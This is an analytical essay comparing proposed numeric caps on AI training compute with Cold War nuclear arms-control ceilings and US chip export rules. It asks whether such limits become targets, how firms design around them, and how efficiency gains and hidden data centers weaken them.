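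The statement covers most of the models but does not settle the size of the largest. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses what the statement means for compute-based treaties. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5, one of the company's biggest models, and expects a run planned for January 2027 to take about 1.5 × 10^27.

These are one informed outsider's guesses about one company, and OpenAI or Google may have trained something larger. Nesov's revisions show how uncertain the guesses are. After Anthropic's disclosure, he cut his estimate of the compute behind an earlier family of Claude models from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

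If public estimates of the largest runs are too high, a cap will look tighter than it is. The 1972 freeze likewise looked tighter when officials defending it compared it with a forecast of 1,000 more Soviet missiles. By 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union had at least signed statements of their forces, and Anthropic's disclosure falls well short of that.

Unreleased models complicate the baseline further. In 1972 "existing levels" included silos that the Soviet Union had begun but not finished. Anthropic has three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The newest scores 186.3 on the company's capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for its best public model, Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心. Negotiators who wanted to freeze AI at existing levels would have to find out about such models and decide whether to count them.

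### Headroom compared with Vladivostok

The simplest measure of headroom is the ratio of the cap to the existing level. A ratio below 1 means a cut, and a ratio above 1 means room to grow. The table uses 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 for the largest existing run and Nesov's 1.5 × 10^27 for the largest planned run. The launcher and missile figures are for 1974.

| Limit | Divided by existing level | Divided by planned level | Effect on existing level |
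|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet launchers: 2,400 | 0.96 | 0.92–0.96 | small cut |
| US launchers: 2,400 | 1.04–1.12 | 1.07–1.20 | some room |
| US MIRVed missiles: 1,320 | about 1.65 | 0.91–1.03 | room for most or all of the plan |
| Soviet MIRVed missiles: 1,320 | very high | 0.68–1.32 | room for a new program |
| AI training: 10^24 | 0.003–0.01 | 0.0007 | cut of at least 99% |
| AI training: 10^25 | 0.03–0.1 | 0.007 | cut of at least 90% |
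| AI training: 10^27 | 3.3–10 | 0.67 | room for 3 to 10 times as much |

The parallel with Vladivostok is an inference from these ratios and not a finding of Koopmanschap and Barten, who were studying enforcement.

None of the four proposals would freeze training at its present size. A freeze would need a cap between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26, but none of the proposed caps falls between 10^25 and 10^27. Proposed AI caps tend to be powers of ten, which makes them very coarse by SALT standards. The highest of the four is a thousand times the lowest, whereas Ford and Brezhnev spent an evening arguing over 200 launchers, about 9 percent of the American force.

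The two lowest caps would cut far more deeply than anything in SALT. Even Carter's 1977 proposal would have removed at most 28 percent of Soviet launchers. A cap of 10^24 operations would also rule out new models trained with as much compute as some that anyone could already download in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They set the cap low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because they expect developers to get more out of each operation before an agreement takes effect.

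Like the Vladivostok limit on American MIRVed missiles, the cap of 10^27 is well above what exists but close to what the leading party may be planning. If Nesov is right about the January run, Anthropic would have to shrink it by a third. If he has overestimated it, as he did the earlier models, the cap might not affect it.

This headroom might not last long. The United States took eleven years to go from 802 MIRVed missiles to 1,198. The researcher Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing much faster than that. If its largest training run also quadrupled every year, it would reach 10^27 in 10 to 20 months. But spending on computing also pays for experiments and for serving customers, and if Kaplan is right about staying below 10^26, the largest run may hardly grow.

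The size of the headroom also affects how much harm a target effect could do. In the earlier model, a political penalty λ of 0.5 added 5 percent to a force of 2,100 launchers under a ceiling of 2,400. With the same λ, a party that wanted a run of 3 × 10^26 under a cap of 10^27 would choose (3 × 10^26 + 0.5 × 10^27) / 1.5, or about 5.3 × 10^26, which is 78 percent more than it wanted. If λ is zero, the cap adds nothing. The early draft of the credit card study found less collusion under higher ceilings, which suggests that a distant cap may influence choices less than this formula implies.

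### Low caps and hidden data centers

The caps that leave the least room on paper are also the easiest to break in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a country actively hides its data centers, others cannot rule out facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, such facilities would reach the caps in these times:

| Cap | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
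| 10^24 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 8 years | 290 days |

A country that relied on satellites could therefore have some confidence in a cap of 10^27 but very little in one of 10^24. Smaller sites are even harder to detect, since a facility with 1,000 H100s can have the same kind of rooftop cooling as a hotel or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a twelve-meter container. The speed threshold of 10^17 operations a second in *A Narrow Path* corresponds to about 100 H100s.

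Low caps would have to rely on tracking the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues propose locating existing chips, following new ones from the factory, and allowing no group of more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. New chips are easier to track because only a handful of companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures showing that 15.7 million of 20.2 million existing chips have been traced to particular companies. They think further work would identify many of the rest but could leave about a million unaccounted for.

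Kissinger's argument that a known ceiling reduces uncertainty is therefore weaker for a low compute cap. An American planner could put some trust in the Vladivostok limit of 2,400, but a planner who feared a hidden data center would get little reassurance from a cap of 10^24 FLOP until inspectors had found most of the chips.

### Proposals for limits in late 2026

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. In November 2026, companies, researchers and an American state made several other proposals for limits, most of them in units other than FLOP.

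Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so lower is better. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected to relying on loss. Radar Digital reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. OpenAI and Anthropic also measure loss on different data, so they could not yet use a common number.

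In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power. In their example, the share that goes to research on new capabilities falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. The amount of computing power used for that research could still grow, because the limit applies only to its share. If a company's total computing power quadrupled in a year, 20 percent of the new total would equal 80 percent of the old one, more than the 66 percent the company had devoted to capabilities research before the limit.

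California may add a cap to its triggers. Recommendations released on 18 November would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would still have to choose a unit and a number for the cap.

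### Political conditions then and now

Specific circumstances led Ford to claim that the United States had an obligation to build up to 2,400 launchers. Congress had demanded equality with a larger Soviet force, officials feared looking weaker, and the Pentagon had a budget to defend.

An AI treaty would also apply the same limits to unequal parties. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the agreement, with the same thresholds for both. In 2025 they put the American lead at around six months. The gap in hardware is much wider. In the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, China accounts for 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips, less than 6 percent, although some of the chips with unknown owners may also be Chinese.

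As in 1974, the leader would lose most from a low common limit and could refuse it. Scher and colleagues concede that the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would mean that the United States "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A cap near the largest planned American run would be easier for Washington to accept and would leave China room to catch up. China could use that room with less hardware than the United States has. If its chips were as fast as H100s, a tenth of them working together could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in less than a year.

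At Vladivostok, each country could make concessions in the category it led in exchange for gains in the other. If the only number to negotiate were a compute limit, the leading country would need some other reason to agree, such as fear of what either country might build.

Fear of falling behind exists in AI, but it does not center on training compute. Scher and colleagues warn that an American pause without China would gain only about six months. Anthropic nevertheless decided in November to postpone the pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, 机器之心 reported, or roughly a quarter of that time. It could do so without publicly falling short of any compute figure, because few outsiders know how large its training runs are. Customers judge a model by what it can do and have no reason to care how much compute went into training it.

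A treaty could change that, as the Vladivostok accord did for launchers. If countries had to declare their largest training runs, as the United States and the Soviet Union declared their launchers at Vienna, a legislator could complain that China had reached 10^27 operations while the United States had stopped at 3 × 10^26. The complaint would make little sense if the smaller American model were better, but it could still have political force. Ford defended the right to the last 200 launchers even though Kissinger had thought them nearly worthless.

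The two cases differ most in their budgets. Ford could use the agreed ceiling to ask Congress for money, but AI developers have been raising and spending money without any such argument. Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company growing at that rate has little need for a treaty to justify its spending. The argument would be more useful to an official who had to ask a legislature to fund a national AI project, or to a developer whose investors had begun to doubt that larger models were worth the cost.

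## How developers and chipmakers respond to numeric limits

No AI company has yet worked under a treaty cap on training compute. The closest precedent is American export controls on AI chips. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has set numeric limits on the chips that companies may sell to China without a license. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has designed several products to stay just within those limits.

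### Chips built to the limit

The original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), restricted chips that reached two thresholds at once. The first, for the speed of a chip's links to other chips, was 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s), according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rule. Link speed matters because developers split large models across many chips that constantly exchange results. The second, for processing power, was 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Regulators multiply the operations, in trillions, by the number of bits to get a measure they now call total processing performance (TPP), so the limit was 600 × 8 = 4,800.

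Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, had a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s. It performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a TPP of 4,992. The bureau probably chose both thresholds to cover the A100.

Only chips that reached both thresholds needed a license, so Nvidia had to lower only one figure. Its A800 for the Chinese market kept the A100's 312 trillion operations per second, according to Lenovo Press, but Nvidia's data sheet lists a link speed of 400 GB/s. A company spokesperson said that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia then did the same with the more powerful H100. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, reported that the Chinese version, the H800, had a link speed of 300 GB/s, compared with 600 for the standard card. Other published figures for the H800 are higher, though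 still below 600.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced these thresholds. It wanted to restrict chips that fell below the old limits but were still useful for training advanced AI. The new thresholds did not include link speed. They combined TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without a density limit, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small chips. For data center chips going to China, the rule worked like this:

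- **License needed, and normally refused:** TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Advance notice needed:** TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to 5.92. The seller had to notify the bureau, which then had 25 days to review the shipment.

Nvidia responded with three new chips, the H20, L20 and L2. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis described them as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. The H20 was the most important. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,368, 1.3 percent below 2,400. Only 78 of the 144 processor blocks in the full chip design are active, which also keeps the density low.

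| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Threshold that Nvidia designed it to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | none |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 600 GB/s (2022) |
| H800 | well above 4,800 | 300 or more, but below 600 | 600 GB/s (2022) |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | TPP of 2,400 (2023) |

When the limits covered link speed, Nvidia reduced it and kept the processing power. After the limits changed to cover only processing power and density, Nvidia reduced the processing power and gave the H20 a link speed of 900 GB/s, 50% above the old limit.

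The H20 also has 96 gigabytes of very fast memory, which the 2023 thresholds did not cover. Memory speed matters most for inference (running a finished model), because the chip must reread the model from memory for each piece of text it produces. The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that the H20 is 20 percent faster at inference. IFP, a think tank that favors stricter controls, points out that inference used to matter little for developing models but now produces synthetic training data and supports reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. As with MIRVs, what regulators had left out became more valuable after they set the limits.

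Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Martin 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, Bloomberg). She acknowledged that companies had traditionally responded to export controls by designing to the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'*. She wanted government engineers to tell companies which capabilities the United States meant to deny China, so that they would not design to a number. The government moved more slowly than she threatened. Nvidia sold the H800 for nearly seven months before the 2023 rule stopped it, and H20 sales continued into 2025.

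### Export rules in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. The H20 met the limits for individual chips, but a separate rule barred exports for use in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. IFP calculated that the buyers could stay below that size only by dividing the chips among roughly 500 data centers, with fewer than 2,700 in each. It thought this unlikely because AI data centers work much better when they are large. Nvidia soon disclosed that the government had told it the exports broke the supercomputer rule.

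The US government later said it would approve H20 sales after all. In January 2026 it began to consider licenses for chips with a TPP below 21,000, almost nine times the 2,400 threshold that Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the new policy also caps memory speed at 6,500 GB/s. The policy covers Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory and a TPP of about 16,000.

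The policy leaves little reason to design another China-only chip like the H20. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* explains that a chip qualifies only if it is readily available in the United States, which in effect excludes such chips. Shipments to China also cannot exceed a set share of American sales.

Under this policy, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100's generation to China in the third quarter of its financial year. By November it had stopped shipping them and left further licensed sales out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

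The latest rule limits Chinese companies' access to chips outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that will provide a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau thinks buyers might pass chips on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 750 H100s, which at 40 percent of full speed would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations.

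The rule adds together data centers that operate as a linked network, to stop companies from dividing the work among sites. On the day it took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to find out whether the bureau might count those sites together, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers. The advice shows how quickly companies start to plan around a number. But lawyers give such advice about any new threshold, and it does not show that anyone has rearranged a data center.

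Buyers may also act before a limit applies. IFP reports that plans to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, leaked nearly six months before the restrictions took effect in December 2024. Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, used the time to stockpile a year's supply. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security responded to a complaint that the 2022 rule had taken effect too quickly, saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts. A negotiated cap could not avoid such a delay, because all parties would know about it months or years before it applied. The Soviet launcher total rose by about 500 in the last year of talks before the 1972 freeze, although Moscow may have planned those launchers anyway.

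### Why the chip record shows restraint and not a race

Nvidia met its limits almost as exactly as the Soviet Union met the limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs, but Nvidia's reasons are much easier to establish. It already made the H100 and wanted to sell it, so q\*, the level it would have chosen freely in the earlier model, was far above the ceiling. It therefore built only up to the ceiling. If the limit had acted as a target, Nvidia would have made a more powerful chip than it otherwise wanted to sell, but the H20 was a weakened version of a chip it already had.

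The controls also cost Nvidia sales. According to Fortune (2024), China once provided as much as a quarter of its data center revenue, but that share fell to a mid-single-digit percentage after the 2023 rule. The controls constrained Chinese developers as well, even though DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s. DeepSeek's chief executive said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money.

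The greatest difference from Vladivostok is political, because the United States imposes export controls on China without its agreement. China never accepted 2,400 TPP as a measure of its standing, so no Chinese official has to defend a shortfall below it. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 in 2025, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. China thus chose to take less than the limit allowed, whereas Ford wanted to keep old bombers so that the United States would reach the Vladivostok ceiling.

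A government acting alone can also change a limit that stops working. The bureau replaced its 2022 thresholds after a year. After Vladivostok, American and Soviet negotiators took almost five years to lower the ceiling from 2,400 to 2,250, because each side needed the other's consent to any change. A treaty limit on AI would be similarly hard to adjust, so an unmeasured feature such as the H20's memory could go uncounted for much longer.

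The chip record is therefore good evidence of substitution, the shift of effort into whatever a limit leaves out, but it provides almost no evidence about whether countries would build up to a common ceiling to look equal.

### Country quotas that never applied

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to a treaty ceiling, because it assigned amounts of computing power to countries. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it divided the world into three groups:

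- **Tier 1:** the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan.
- **Tier 2:** all countries outside the other two groups.
- **Tier 3:** Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia.

Parts of the rule's licensing policy depended on a quota for each country, which capped the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the advanced chips that companies could export there over a set period. The quota was 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

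Giving very different countries the same quota has some of the same effects as setting equal ceilings for unequal forces. The quota could restrict a large country with ambitious plans while allowing a small one far more than it had considered buying. A minister in the small country might then argue for a larger national data center by pointing to the unused part of the quota, as Ford did when he argued for launchers.

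Governments had almost no chance to behave that way. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the bureau formally rescinded it in November 2026, noting that the rule had never been enforced. Morrison Foerster recalls protests from industry and from American partners and allies over the rule's impact. Those protests suggest that some governments saw the rule as a burden, but they don't show whether any would have treated its quota as an entitlement or bought chips just to use it up.

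### Training runs near 10^25 and 10^26

A developer that wanted to avoid the duties in AI laws could stop a training run just short of the compute threshold that triggers them. If many did so, unusually many runs would use slightly less than 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and unusually few would use slightly more. Economists call this pattern bunching. It would be good evidence that developers were sizing runs to stay below the thresholds, since nothing technical changes at an exact power of ten.

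Whether training runs bunch in this way remains an open question, and outside estimates are too rough to answer it well. A run of 9 × 10^25 is only 18 percent smaller than one of 1.1 × 10^26. Errors like the one that made Nesov halve an estimate for Anthropic could scatter a real cluster across both sides of the threshold. They could also create a false cluster, for example if an analyst assumed a company wanted to stay under the threshold and chose an estimate to match. A convincing test would need developers' own records for dozens of runs, including those they never released.

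Anthropic's disclosures offer a little evidence that this one developer was not aiming just below the threshold of 10^26 operations, since many of its models used far fewer. The duties that apply above the threshold, such as publishing a safety framework, also cost little compared with a frontier training run, so a large developer has little reason to weaken a model to avoid them. Smaller developers near the European threshold of 10^25 have more reason to do so.

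The result also depends on which operations count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends counting only pre-training. An explanatory passage in the EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model for particular uses, and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. If a developer used 9.5 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 14 percent as many for fine-tuning, the total would be about 1.08 × 10^25. The model would exceed the threshold under the Act's method but not under Heim and Koessler's.

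They had sensible reasons for leaving out later training in 2024, when it used little compute and developers often repeated it many times on the same model. But they also cite estimates that improvements from later training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a cap counted only pre-training, a developer could move much of its effort to later training, much as Nvidia shifted from processing power to memory in its chips.

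### More capability from each operation

Even a complete count of operations would miss gains in training efficiency from better model designs, data and training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that this efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so a training run could match one about six times as large from a year earlier.

Researchers call the adjusted figure effective compute. If C is the cap and efficiency multiplies by g each year, the effective compute allowed after t years is C × g^t. With g = 6, a cap that never changes permits 6² = 36 times as much after two years:

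| Years after agreement | Effective compute under a fixed cap of 10^25 | Cap that would keep effective compute at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

At this rate, the effective compute allowed under a fixed cap grows tenfold in about 15 months. In less than four years, the strictest proposed treaty cap, 10^24, would allow as much effective compute as the loosest, 10^27, would today.

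The number of warheads per Soviet launcher rose about 3.5-fold between 1974 and 1986. Effective compute per operation would rise that much in about eight months. Warheads were also easier to limit. A missile's throw-weight physically limited how many it could carry, and SALT II could freeze the number on each missile type because the two countries could watch flight tests. Nobody knows of a similar physical limit on how much algorithms can improve, and a developer can keep a better algorithm secret.

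The comparison is imperfect because effective compute is a statistical estimate, not a count of objects. A 36-fold increase means only that a developer would once have needed 36 times as many operations to train the model, not that the model is 36 times as capable or dangerous.

Efficiency gains would make an equal compute cap unequal in practice. If one country's developers were six months ahead in algorithms, they would get about √6, or 2.4, times as much from the same number of operations. Critics of SALT complained for years about the Soviet advantage in throw-weight, which was about two to one. A legislator whose country was behind in algorithms could make a similar complaint about the cap.

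Heim and Koessler recognized that efficiency gains weaken a threshold, but they expected this to happen gradually and did not consider it a deliberate way around the rules. That is reasonable for a threshold that brings models to a regulator's attention. But efficiency gains weaken a cap whether or not developers intend to evade it, and a tenfold gain in 15 months is fairly fast.

The strongest objection to the 36-fold figure is that efficiency research needs compute. Developers find better methods by running experiments, and the benefits of some methods appear only in large runs. Researchers also measured the sixfold rate while computing power was growing rapidly. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute for leading models grows about fourfold a year. If an agreement stopped that growth, efficiency would probably improve more slowly.

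How much an agreement slows research on efficiency depends on what it limits. A cap on the size of each training run doesn't limit the number of runs. At 40 percent of full speed, 100,000 H100s could complete about 126 runs of 10^25 operations in a year. A developer that could no longer use those chips for one enormous run might use more of them for efficiency experiments, as Britain and Japan used shipyards to build cruisers after the Washington treaty limited battleships. The cap could then speed up some of this research, though not the part that depends on larger runs.

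An agreement that also limited total computing power would slow efficiency gains more. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, a fixed cap would permit four times as much effective compute after two years.

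## Limits designed not to become targets

A ceiling can become a target only for a country that is below it. The obvious remedy is to set the limit below what both sides already have. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991.

### Ceilings below existing forces

START I limited each country to 1,600 launchers and 6,000 warheads. The ceilings came down in three stages after the treaty entered into force:

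| | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| United States, September 1990 | 2,246 | 10,563 |
| Soviet Union, September 1990 | 2,500 | 10,271 |
| Ceiling after three years | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| Ceiling after five years | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| Ceiling after seven years | 1,600 | 6,000 |

No stage of the treaty left either country room to expand its 1990 forces. Planners also could not settle at an interim ceiling, because each one would drop again two years later. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty, which made each side phase out more than 4,000 warheads, as a precedent for setting their compute cap below the largest existing training runs.

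Such limits are hard to agree on, because both governments must want smaller forces and pay to destroy working weapons. SALT II's ceiling was to drop only once, by 150 launchers, and the Soviet Union never made that reduction. START I took effect only in December 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and the two sides finished their cuts in December 2001.

By then the United States had about 5,950 warheads, within 1 percent of the limit, although it had fewer than 1,240 of the 1,600 launchers allowed. Congress had helped keep the force that large. The defense authorization act for 1998 barred the Pentagon from cutting missiles, bombers and submarines below the levels planned under START I until the next treaty, START II, took effect. Supporters of the ban wanted to keep a bargaining chip while the Russian parliament delayed ratification. Congress repealed the ban only at the end of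 2001. A ceiling set below existing forces gives nobody a reason to build up, but it can still become a minimum as countries reduce their forces.

### Counting warheads instead of launchers

START I limited warheads as well as launchers, and held each side's total throw-weight to about 54 percent of the Soviet level. It counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile. New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile. From February 2018, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers.

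Counting real warheads required each country to let the other's inspectors look at the front end of its missiles, which neither would have allowed in 1974. Even with inspections, the count was incomplete, because a bomber counted as one warhead whatever it carried and warheads in storage didn't count.

The figures that the two governments exchanged under New START show whether Russia built up to the launcher limit:

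| | US, Feb. 2011 | Russia, Feb. 2011 | Limit | US, Sept. 2022 | Russia, Sept. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed launchers | 882 | 521 | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |

Russia began with 521 launchers, 179 below the limit. Its total fell as low as 473, and more than eleven years later it was still 160 below the limit. If its total would otherwise have stayed at 521, Russia filled 11 percent of the headroom, which corresponds to a political price λ of only about 0.12 in the earlier model. In 2022 Russia also had 119 fewer launchers than the United States and apparently tolerated the gap, though Ford had considered a similar gap politically impossible. Russia may have tolerated it because warheads had become the main measure of equality, and it was not behind in warheads.

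Russia did not need a treaty to prompt it to deploy 1,549 warheads, although that total, one below the limit, makes the limit look more like a target. It had 1,796 deployed warheads in 2016, before the limit applied, and came down to 1,444 by the deadline. Either the treaty restrained Russia, or Russia already wanted roughly the number the limit allowed.

Negotiators can also add a general promise not to circumvent the limits, to cover whatever the limits don't count. Kissinger noted in December 1974 that the Soviets had not even asked for one. Ambassador Johnson thought a well-worded promise would serve American interests because it could stop Moscow from building up weapons outside the central limits. SALT II included such a promise, but Moscow kept deploying the SS-20. For AI, Scher and colleagues rely on a more specific measure. They would restrict research into better algorithms, though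 they admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

### A ban instead of a number

A ban leaves no room to build up to a limit. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, including the SS-20. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Both countries ended with zero, so neither could look inferior or had to build missiles to become equal.

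A limit of zero is also easier to check than a higher ceiling. Under a limit of 100 missiles, an observer who sees one learns very little, but under a ban that missile is a violation. But each side must give up the whole class of weapon. The INF Treaty achieved this partly by leaving out similar missiles on ships and aircraft. It also left out China, which was free to build the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union had given up. The United States withdrew in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation.

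Scher and colleagues' draft agreement also begins with a ban, in this case on developing superintelligence. Inspectors can recognize an SS-20, but nobody knows exactly which training run would produce a superintelligence. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorized development that breaks its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Its main limits on training are numerical, because even a ban on dangerous AI needs a ceiling on something measurable.

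### Unequal limits

If each country's limit matches its own plans, neither has room to grow. Kissinger would have preferred such an arrangement at Vladivostok, but Ford thought he could not sell it at home. Japan did accept a lower number in the Washington naval treaty, the 3 in its 5:5:3 ratio, but after failing to win parity it gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a party could end the treaty after its initial term of about 14 years by giving two years' notice, without giving a reason.

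A limit on shares, like the one Dean and Larsen propose for AI companies' computing power, is a possible compromise. Under a cap of 15 percent on research into new capabilities, a company with ten times as much computing power as a rival could still do ten times as much of that research. A country that was behind might see this as another version of the naval ratios.

### Expiry dates and the end of New START

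An expiry date limits how long a number can last, whether it was chosen well or badly. New START had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American noncompliance, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast on arms control, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while Washington and Moscow talked. The talks produced no treaty. When the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time. Washington had not accepted because it wanted a better agreement that included China. The newspaper's source said that the two governments were not discussing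 the subject and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, blamed the American position. He said Washington had declared itself ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", according to *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He apparently meant its ability to put stored warheads back on missiles. In a November declaration, Russia's military allies also expressed regret that the limits had lapsed, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START Not Implemented* (2026).

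Some signs since then have been friendlier. The American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi agreed at a summit in Shenzhen that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026). Most of this account comes from Russian officials and media, who have an interest in presenting Moscow as the side that wanted to keep the limits.

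The end of New START may eventually show whether its limits had been holding either country back. Ten months is too short to build many missiles, although either country could put stored warheads back on existing missiles sooner. Russia also stopped sharing data when it suspended the treaty, so outsiders can no longer compare declared totals from both governments.

### Capping first and reducing later

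All of these designs require more of the parties than a loose ceiling does. The argument for starting with a loose ceiling is that it is easier to agree on and prepares for later cuts. Kissinger made this argument to the National Security Council on 2 December 1974. While forces were still growing, he said, "we didn't have an agreed base from which to begin reductions". William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, agreed that the two countries had to cap the arms race before they could discuss reductions.

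The argument is reasonable, because a 20 percent cut means little if the two sides disagree about what to count or one is adding 200 launchers a year. But Kissinger also advised against seeming too anxious for reductions. The administration first had to support its defense budget, and he did not want Moscow to think Washington was eager to change the agreement before the two leaders had signed a treaty. Schlesinger warned Ford that some would say the accord reduced the incentive for reductions until 1980. He presented this as a criticism Ford could answer, not as his own opinion.

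The critics he had in mind were too optimistic about the date, since START I came almost 17 years after Vladivostok. Its combined limit of 12,000 warheads was close to the 12,382 that Norris and Cochran count for the two countries in 1974, although START's rules counted fewer bomber weapons. After those years of negotiation, and another ten spent ratifying and carrying out the treaty, the superpowers had returned to roughly the combined total they had when they agreed on a base in 1974. The Soviet share was larger, because most of the growth had been Soviet.

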